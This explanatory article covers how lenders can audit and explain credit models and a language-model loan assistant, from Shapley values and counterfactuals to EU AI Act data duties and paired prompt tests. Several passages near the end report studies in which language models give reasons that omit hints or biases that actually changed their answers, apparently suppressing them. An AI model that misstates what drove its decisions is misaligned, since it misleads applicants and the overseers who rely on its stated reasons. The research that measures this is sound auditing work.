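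In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In smaller models, the most influential passages often shared words with the output, while in larger ones they tended to share its theme. Influence across languages was also stronger in larger models, which is another reason not to judge a model's performance in a language only by the amount of training text in that language.

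Other tools search the training data for text that matches a language model's output. *OLMoTrace* by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) finds long word-for-word matches, usually within seconds, for models whose developers have released their training data. A match shows that the words were in the data, but not that they caused the output. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect whether the model produces it. None of these methods measures how well a model serves a group, so they are more useful for investigating a poor test result than for replacing the test.

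### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must use suitable labelling practices and check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, which is what the branch manager wanted to know.

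For credit scoring, these duties have been postponed to December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Even then, the developer's technical documentation is for the authorities that assess compliance, and the community group won't be able to demand it under Article 10.

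The Act has a separate disclosure rule for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must publish a summary of the training content using a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One stated aim is to help companies that build on these models assess the diversity of the data. But the template asks for so little detail that it can't help them much:

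- Developers choose from three size bands for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that language models process.
- They describe the languages covered, but need to describe other characteristics of the overall data, such as demographics, only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide.
- For content their own crawlers collected from the web, they describe its geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken.
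- They don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources.

The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The lender's credit model does only one job, so the rule doesn't cover it.

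### What large developers disclose

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five such summaries by 12 January 2026. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. All three have since done so for some of their models. On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

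The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries. By late 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Small developers with open datasets did best. The French company Pleias received A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus received A for transparency and A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+. The grades are AIAL's judgement, and its list of missing summaries is preliminary.

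Those grades reflect missing details about the data's sources. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, but did not say which version.

It can also be hard to tell which model a summary describes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies the same information on types and quantities of data to all later releases in the model's life cycle. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) describes a deliberate effort to include diverse languages, such as Basque and Breton. A Breton speaker can learn from this that the data includes Breton, but not how much, and would still have to test how well the model performs in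 Breton.

### Missing group labels and privacy

The lender can tell from applicants' files which of them have little credit history, but it can't compare ethnic groups if it has no record of their ethnicity. In the US, Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about race for loans other than mortgages.

Analysts sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) showed that treating the most likely race as certain can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is. The lender could ask volunteers to state their ethnic origin, but the people who agree may differ from those who don't.

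The European Union loosened its rules in July 2026 by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. The article allows developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems, but doesn't require bias checks in these cases. The Commission had proposed a looser test. The EU's data-protection bodies opposed this in a January 2026 opinion, according to the National Law Review, and lawmakers restored the stricter wording.

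The conditions require that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, be inadequate for the purpose. The organization must also restrict access to the sensitive data, record its reasons for using it, and delete it once the bias has been corrected. It can't give other parties access to the data, so if the lender collected applicants' ethnic origin, it would probably have to run the test itself and send the developer only the error rates. This would take more work than handing over the files, but the lender could show the results to the regulator.

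### Documentation that nobody can check

A developer could respond to the community group by adding 3,000 newcomer loans to the training data and announcing that newcomers are now well represented. The larger count would not give the group evidence that the model makes better decisions. If the data is confidential, nobody outside the company can check the count, or whether the developer has wrongly classed people who returned from a year abroad as newcomers.

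The lender's contract could require the developer to give an independent reviewer access to the data under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer might draw 100 of the supposed newcomer loans at random and compare each with the original application and repayment record. If 30 of them went to people who had lived in the country for decades, the developer would have to correct its count.

If the developer refuses access to the training data, the lender can still test the model on its own borrowers, as Buolamwini and Gebru tested face classifiers on photographs of politicians. The 185 cases would show how often the model misjudges people with little credit history.

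## When the demand is to know what makes the output change

The applicant who plans to reapply in the spring wants to know whether paying off a credit card first would help. The lender can find out in seconds by setting the card balance to zero in a copy of the application and running the model again. Anyone who can run a model can test it this way, and the result is hard to dispute because it comes from the model itself.

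Knowing which changes to try is harder. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations, and most applicants can't run the model at all. Researchers developed explanation algorithms to summarize how outputs depend on inputs, so they suit this demand better than they suit the other four. The best-known ones work well with models that score or classify cases from a list of features, as credit models do. Language models, whose inputs are passages of text, raise further problems.

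### A model simple enough to read

Suppose a small credit union estimates each applicant's risk of default from two facts and refuses anyone whose risk is 0.25 or more:

| Applicant | Risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.10 | Approve |
| High debt only | 0.14 | Approve |
| Missed payments only | 0.20 | Approve |
| Both problems | 0.34 | Refuse |

The credit union could publish this model as a points score. Everyone starts with 10 points, missed payments add 10, high debt adds 4, and having both adds another 10. The credit union refuses anyone with 25 points or more. Applicants could work out their own scores and see what would change the decision, so nobody would need a separate explanation.

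*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using readable models like this one instead of explaining opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that reproduced everything the model computes would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the people who receive it can't tell which group they are in.

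An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs from the model. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other facts correlated with race. If so, ProPublica found a real pattern in the scores but not the calculation that produced them.

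Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models need not be less accurate where the data consists of meaningful features, as it does in lending. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistyped 1% of the entries at random, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one error. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from being able to read the results, which helped it find faults in the data.

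This evidence comes mostly from before 2019 and partly from Rudin's own projects, and other researchers still say that complex models are often more accurate. A lender can check whether this is true for its own loans by asking the developer to train a readable model on the same data and compare the two models on loans that weren't used to train either. If the readable model makes 102 errors in 2,000 loans and the opaque one makes 100, the lender has little reason to accept the opaque one. The developer may resist because it is hard to charge for each prediction when customers can work out the predictions themselves.

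### Dividing the risk between two problems

Suppose the credit union gets the same four outputs from a neural network that nobody can read. It could explain a refusal with SHAP, probably the most popular feature-attribution method. SHAP uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's risk and that of a reference applicant.

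The Shapley value of feature *j* is:

φ*ⱼ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *j*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. This amounts to starting with the reference applicant, switching one feature at a time to the applicant's value, and recording how much each switch changes the output. The Shapley value of *j* is the average change from switching *j*, taken over every possible order.

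With two features there are only two orders. The reference applicant has neither problem:

| Order of switching | Change from missed payments | Change from high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, then high debt | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.14 |
| High debt, then missed payments | 0.34 − 0.14 = 0.20 | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The attributions add up to 0.24, the difference between 0.34 and 0.10. On their own, missed payments add 0.10 and high debt adds 0.04. The remaining 0.10 appears only when someone has both problems, and the formula splits it equally between them.

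The result depends heavily on the reference. If the credit union compared the applicant with someone who had high debt but no missed payments, missed payments would get 0.20 and high debt would get zero. SHAP usually averages over many reference applicants from the training data, which makes the choice of reference less arbitrary but harder to notice.

### Finding a change that would reverse the refusal

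A counterfactual explanation starts from the decision. If *x* is the refused application and *f* is the model, the usual aim is to find a new application *x*′ that:

minimizes distance(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) < 0.25

The applicant's risk would be 0.14 without the missed payments and 0.20 without the high debt, so either change alone would reverse the refusal.

The attributions don't show how paying off the debt would change the applicant's risk. An applicant who subtracted the 0.09 attributed to high debt from their risk of 0.34 would get 0.25 and conclude that they would still be refused after paying it off. In fact their risk would fall by 0.14, to 0.20, because the extra risk from having both problems would also disappear.

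Both explanations are correct. Shapley values divide a difference in risk between features, and a counterfactual identifies a change that would alter the decision. If the credit union lowered its refusal threshold to a risk of 0.15, the attributions would stay the same, but paying off the debt would no longer be enough for approval. At a threshold of 0.12, the applicant would have to solve both problems.

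High debt has the smaller attribution, yet it may be more useful for the applicant to know about, since people can pay off a debt but can't undo a missed payment. Someone has to list the possible changes and decide, for example, whether repaying $3,000 is a smaller change than waiting a year, because a computer can't work this out from the data.

Changing one input also tends to change others. If the applicant uses savings to pay off the credit card, the lender should lower the savings figure before rerunning the model.

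### Nearby cases and averages

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one output by fitting a simple model that approximates the original model for similar inputs. It makes many altered copies of an application and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original application, and reports the coefficient of each feature.

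The scores depend on how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. In a basic version of LIME that gave the credit union's four cases equal weight, missed payments would score 0.15 and high debt 0.09, the same as their Shapley values. If almost all the weight went to the closest cases instead, the scores would approach 0.20 and 0.14, the effects of removing each problem alone.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares such approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An approximation that is accurate for one applicant may mislead people about the model as a whole. A linear approximation can also miss that a feature's effect varies with how much the feature changes, or that it depends on another feature. Mittelstadt and colleagues think approximations can still be useful,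 but people need to know where they stop working.

Partial dependence describes overall behaviour instead of one decision. To see how missed payments affect risk, the credit union would take all its applicants, record each as having missed payments, and average the model's outputs. It would then repeat this with each recorded as having no missed payments. If a quarter of its applicants had high debt, the averages would be 0.235 and 0.11, a difference of 0.125.

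No applicant's risk would change by that amount, because missed payments add 0.20 for people with high debt and 0.10 for everyone else. Individual conditional expectation curves show this by plotting a separate line for each applicant. Both methods can also create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and the model's outputs for them may be meaningless.

### When explanation methods disagree

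Many data scientists use several explanation methods on the same prediction and hope they will agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

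The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on court records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. One of their measures is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

This measure can overstate agreement. The court data had only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so any two lists had to share at least three features, and random lists would score about 0.71 on average. Stricter measures, which also compared the order of the features or the direction of their effects, showed more disagreement. For a neural network trained on the court data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.

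The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 features, than on the court data. They also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on simpler models. They therefore seem to agree least where people most need help, although LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when they scored whole regions instead of single pixels.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. The credit union can correctly report 0.09 or 0.14 for high debt, depending on whether it is dividing up the risk or removing the debt. Almost all the interviewees knew that scores from different methods weren't comparable, so they looked at order and direction instead. But when Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, most relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

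### What an attribution can't tell an applicant

Even a single method, correctly applied, may not answer the applicant's question. Suppose a model uses only debt as a percentage of income. The reference applicant's figure is 20% and the refused applicant's is 40%. Here are two versions of the model:

| Debt as a share of income | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
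| 30% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 35% | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| 40% (applicant) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Debt gets a Shapley value of 0.20 in both models, because the applicant's risk is 0.20 above the reference. Reducing debt to 35% would lower the applicant's risk in model A and raise it in model B. Nobody could tell from the attribution which model the lender was using.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem extends to every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

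Suppose someone uses only an attribution to judge whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the worst case of each kind and show that:

chance of being right about a falling model ≤ 1 − chance of being right about a rising model

A person who is right 90% of the time in the worst rising case can therefore be right at most 10% of the time in the worst falling case. Tossing a coin meets the same limit, with 50% in both cases. The proof takes two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant and changes their behavior further from the applicant until their attributions match, as in the table above.

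The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to behave differently in different regions of the input space. That includes neural networks but not linear models, which attributions describe correctly. The theorem is also about worst cases, so it leaves open whether attributions work for the models people actually build.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small neural networks trained on five standard tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They checked whether someone could use attributions to tell which way to change a feature, or to tell if the model was sensitive to it. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only nearby cases sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

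People use SHAP to predict the effect of a small change, though a defender could fairly say that it compares a case with a reference and was never meant to do this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

Their remedy is to decide exactly what the question is and then run the model many times. To find out whether a model responds to a feature at all, an auditor can try *n* random changes of up to δ. If the smallest effect that matters is ε and the output can't change faster than *L* for each unit of input, the chance of detecting the effect is at least:

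1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000, which is still only about two months of applications for the lender.

### When the explainer has something to hide

All of this assumes that the company wants to explain its model accurately. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company can exploit the way LIME and SHAP work. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble real applications. A lender could train a second model to recognize these cases, then apply a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless rule to the artificial ones. The resulting chart would show only the harmless rule.

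A company may not need to cheat to hide what matters in a decision. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, reported on a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished between cooperative and adversarial settings. An engineer explaining a model to a colleague wants the explanation to be accurate, but a lender that has refused a loan may not, because applicants could use an accurate explanation to make the smallest change that gets them approved. The lender can choose from so many methods and configurations that it can usually find an explanation that is faithful by some definition and still hides what matters. The credit union, for instance, could remove high debt from its chart by choosing a reference applicant who also had high debt.

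According to Jessica's report, von Luxburg concluded that laws guaranteeing a right to explanation miss this point, which is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. Nobody can easily prove that an attribution of 0.09 is misleading, but a regulator can test "We would have approved you without the debt" by rerunning the model. It can also choose the method and the reference itself. To avoid Slack's trick, the regulator should make small, realistic changes to real applications, which are much harder for a detector to recognize, and compare the results with the lender's logs.

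### Proposals for more dependable explanations

When explanation methods disagree, one response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them, and letting the developer control how much they disagree. This might produce models that are easier to explain, but several methods can agree and still be wrong.

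*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) tries to deal with that by setting two requirements. Each method must first be robust, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Methods with the same purpose must then agree with each other. If the main reason a method gives for refusing a loan changes from debt to age when the applicant's income rises by $10, the lender should distrust that method before comparing it with any other.

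The requirement that explanations differ matters because a method that always gave the same answer would be perfectly consistent. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment in which maps of the most important parts of an image looked strikingly similar for trained networks and for networks that had learned nothing. Their two requirements are useful for rejecting bad explanations. But Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and they haven't yet tested how often explanations that meet both requirements are right.

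In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), including von Luxburg, suggest that companies state what people can and can't conclude from an explanation. They imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, whose bank tells her she needs a balance of $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She is assuming that a larger balance would never count against her and that being 34 won't matter. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false.

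An explanation card would tell her. The researchers made a sample card for a simple model trained on German credit data from the 1970s, which advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutsche Marks. The card adds that:

- the advice still holds if the applicant saves more than that
- housing and other loans make no difference
- a new job or another dependant might change the decision
- the advice no longer holds if the applicant opens a checking account

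The last condition is strange, and a bank that had to print it might want to find out why its model behaved that way.

The card relies on a region of stability, a range of values around the suggested application within which the model always approves. Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual with such a region gives information about the model. Without one, it gives information only if the same change would also work for similar applicants. The region could still be too small to be useful, so its size has to be on the card.

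They also designed a card for SHAP. It is more technical, because SHAP scores behave like separate effects only when the model is additive, meaning that no feature's effect depends on another feature's value. The credit union's model isn't additive, since having both problems adds extra risk. In one of the researchers' examples, older heart patients had higher SHAP scores for age, yet raising a particular patient's age lowered the predicted risk. The card plots scores for 50 similar patients and shows how far the prediction could move when only age changes. If that range is too wide, the doctor knows not to rely on the scores.

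The researchers haven't yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings, and a company has to do extra analysis to produce them. A card from a dishonest company could be false too, but an auditor can check its claims. The auditor could generate 1,000 applications inside the region of stability and see whether the model approves them all.

### Which reasons belong in a refusal notice

The principal reasons in a US refusal notice must accurately describe the factors the lender used, but the law doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) showed that common faithfulness tests can give opposite results for the same explanation.

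The comparison covers eight tests in three groups. Some check whether attributions predict how the output changes. Others remove the features listed in an explanation and measure how much the output changes. The rest keep only those features and check whether the output stays the same.

One of their examples shows why the choice matters. An applicant has four problems. Missed payments add 3 points to the model's risk score and recent credit applications add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points together but nothing separately. The total is 9.5 points above the reference. Here is how two possible notices would compare:

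| Reasons in the notice | Points removed by correcting them | Points they produce alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and recent applications | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments and heavy credit use | 7 | 3 |

The notice that mentions heavy credit use does better in a test that removes the named problems, while the other notice does better in a test that keeps only those problems. Both results are correct, so more testing won't settle the choice between the notices.

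Shanklin and colleagues applied their analysis to a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that chooses the reasons with the largest Shapley values. The procedure would give missed payments 3 points, recent applications 2.5, and the other two problems, including heavy credit use, 2 each. A notice with two reasons would leave out heavy credit use, even though correcting it alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either problem on the notice. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

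Ranking problems by the effect of correcting each one alone is also an incomplete answer. Suppose the model adds a single penalty if an applicant has either or both of two problems. For someone who has both, correcting one wouldn't remove the penalty, so neither problem would appear to matter.

The purpose of the notice settles some of these choices. The notice explains why the lender didn't approve the applicant and should help them see where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing them with someone close to the approval threshold. One of the regulator's examples does this. The Wells Fargo procedure allows it too, but the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a much stronger applicant. There is still no settled way to treat problems that matter only in combination. A lender could reduce this difficulty by listing the principal reasons and adding any single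 correction that would have reversed the refusal.

### Matching the method to the question

Zhong separates questions about why something happened, why something else didn't, what would happen if an input changed, how to get a different result, and what the general pattern is. Once the lender knows which of these someone is asking, it can choose a method:

| Exact question | Method | What to watch for |
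|---|---|---|
| Would paying off my card get me approved? | Rerun the model with that change | Other inputs that would change too |
| What could I change to get approved? | Counterfactual explanation | Changes I can't make, and advice that soon stops working |
| Why is my risk higher than that of someone you just approved? | Shapley values with that person as the reference | Problems that matter only in combination |
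| What matters most for applications very like mine? | LIME | How close a case has to be to count |
| How does debt usually affect the output? | Partial dependence, with a line for each applicant | Averages that fit nobody |
| Does the model respond to postcode at all? | Many reruns with different postcodes | Other inputs that reveal the same information |
| What is the whole rule? | A readable model | Whether it makes more errors |

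### Predicting outputs that nobody has seen

The lender can test an explanation from any method by using it to predict the model's output. The credit union's attributions suggest that an applicant with both problems would have a risk of 0.25 without the debt and 0.19 without the missed payments. The model's actual outputs are 0.20 and 0.14, which the points score predicts exactly.

For a larger model, the lender could take 100 refused applications that weren't used to produce the explanation and make one or two realistic changes to each. Someone who has the explanation but can't run the model would write down which of the changed applications they expect it to approve, before the lender runs the model on them. Finding out whether ordinary applicants could make the same predictions requires a separate study of users.

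What a score means depends on the mix of cases. If only 10 of the 100 changes led to approval, a person who predicted refusal every time would score 90% without understanding the model. With 50 approvals and 50 refusals, someone who guessed at random would get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time. The lender should include some cases where two inputs change together and some outside any region of stability, since a high score on easy cases may hide where the explanation fails.

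The lender should also repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. Suppose the lender has told 200 refused applicants what they would need to change, and the developer then releases a new version. The lender can run all 200 applications, with the suggested changes made, through the new version. If it refuses 30 of them, the lender should either honour its advice or write to those people before they pay off a debt or wait a year for nothing.

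## Understanding what drives a language model's answers

Suppose the lender also starts using an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads the supporting letters that some applicants send, recommends approving or refusing each loan, and writes a paragraph of reasons. People will want to know what makes its recommendations change, as they did with the credit model, but a letter doesn't come as a list of features.

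Feature attribution can score each word in a letter, but a word's effect usually depends on the words around it. Deleting "not" from "I have not missed a payment" reverses its meaning. Shapley values also need a reference value for each input, and it isn't clear what that would be for a sentence. The scores are meant to divide up a number, so they are hard to apply when the output is a paragraph of reasons.

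Systems that learn their own representations of data raise similar problems even if they don't read text. *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, by projectvail, gives the example of the payments company Stripe, which used to detect fraud with separate features and could trace which ones had triggered an alert. Stripe then built a model that learned numerical representations from billions of transactions, and its detection rate rose from 59% to 97%. But staff can no longer attribute an alert to a single feature, such as too many transactions.

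The lender can still change the text and see what happens, read the assistant's reasons, or inspect the calculations inside the model.

### Changing one thing in the prompt

The prompt is all the text a language model receives, here the lender's instructions and the applicant's letter. A paired test runs a prompt twice, changing one detail. Suppose the lender gives each of 500 letters to the assistant twice, once with a name common among long-settled families and once with a name common among newcomers. The recommendation differs in 30 pairs. In 22 of these the newcomer's name leads to refusal, and in the other 8 it leads to approval.

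If names made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven is:

*p* = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 8)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016

C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flips out of 30. The calculation is an exact two-sided sign test. It ignores the 470 pairs that didn't flip, but the size of the effect depends on them. The newcomers' names led to 14 more refusals in 500 letters, an increase of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval about 0.7 to 4.9 points).

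This is good evidence that the name affected the recommendations, because nothing else in the prompts differed. The assistant didn't mention the name in its stated reasons for any of the 30 pairs, so those reasons can't fully explain the recommendations.

The test doesn't show which applicants lost out because of their names. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same letter can get different recommendations. Random flips should go both ways equally often, so they can't easily explain a split of 22 to 8, but some of the 22 may still be random. The lender could run each of those letters 20 times under each name. If a letter led to refusal 18 times under one name and 5 times under the other, the name clearly mattered.

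It also isn't clear what about the names mattered. If the lender used only one name from each group, the assistant might have responded to the age or social class that the name suggested, so it is better to use many names. The test also doesn't show which recommendation was right, since the assistant may have been too harsh under one name or too lenient under the other. Trying many characteristics, like testing many groups, makes a false alarm more likely, so the lender should check a surprising result by repeating the test on new letters.

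*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports paired tests of seven language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model read 30 of the applications, suggested factors that might affect decisions, and wrote versions of the applications with each factor added or removed. The researchers flagged a factor if it met two conditions. Changing it had to flip decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, after correcting for the number of factors tested, and the tested model had to cite it as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

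Five of the seven models favoured women. Two favoured formal writing, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by other strengths in the other. All the race, religion and gender effects that the researchers flagged favoured women and minorities, the opposite of the result imagined for the lender. Nobody should therefore assume the direction of an effect before testing.

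To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one model to apply secret biases, and the method detected 34 of 40. But the method can't find a factor that nobody thinks to test, and rewriting an application can change more than intended. The researchers' quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors because of problems like this. The models in the study date from 2025, so a lender needs to test the version it uses.

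Changing the prompt can also reveal the cause of a single strange answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for unexpected answers and tries 5 to 15 edits to explain each one. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B said that a line of code picked a random number from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", and when the system renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names had misled the model about what the arithmetic did. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2.

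### Reading the model's reasons

Asking the assistant for its reasons is much easier, but experiments suggest that the accuracy of its answer depends on the model and the situation. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide, seems to go too far in warning that the answer "almost certainly won't be accurate".

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a 2025 study whose method later researchers have often copied, Anthropic tested how faithfully this reasoning reflects what drove the answer. It asked two models multiple-choice exam questions, then asked them again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7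 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type predicted this rate better than model size did.

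A lender that keeps only the assistant's final answer will lose much of the evidence of what influenced it. In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognize a hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The answers may also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

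These percentages are less precise than they look. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Models released in 2026 still follow planted hints, though less readily when the hint is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints fairly often and rarely mention them. But for many of the newest models, developers show only a summary of the reasoning, so an outsider can't tell whether the hint was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary.

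Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked if one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked if it is shorter.

Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task, according to research summarized in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). On easier tasks, the reasoning can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. The lender's assistant probably needs written steps to add up a year of irregular income, but not to form an overall impression of a letter. The lender should therefore be more cautious about the reasons the assistant gives for its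 impression.

A model may have no special insight into its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their own answers. The models improved a lot, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well. Asking a model about itself may therefore be no better than asking another model trained on its past answers.

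Debevoise replies that loan officers can't fully account for their decisions either, but an assistant is easier to test than a loan officer. If the assistant cites unstable income, the lender can edit the letter to describe a permanent job and run the assistant on it several times. If the assistant still recommends refusal every time, the lender should investigate further before putting unstable income in the refusal notice.

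### Finding concepts inside the model

A language model holds its intermediate results in artificial neurons, and the value of a neuron at a given moment is called its activation. Most neurons respond to many unrelated concepts, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that looks for combinations of neurons that each stand for one concept. Researchers call these combinations features too, although they are different from the input features of a credit model. The method works like this:

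1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one point inside it.
2. Train the autoencoder to rewrite each set of activations *x* as a sum of features, *x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *d*ᵢ is a fixed pattern across the neurons and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active.
3. Make the training minimize ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). The first part penalizes inaccurate copies and the second penalizes using a lot of features, with λ setting the balance.
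4. Read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label.

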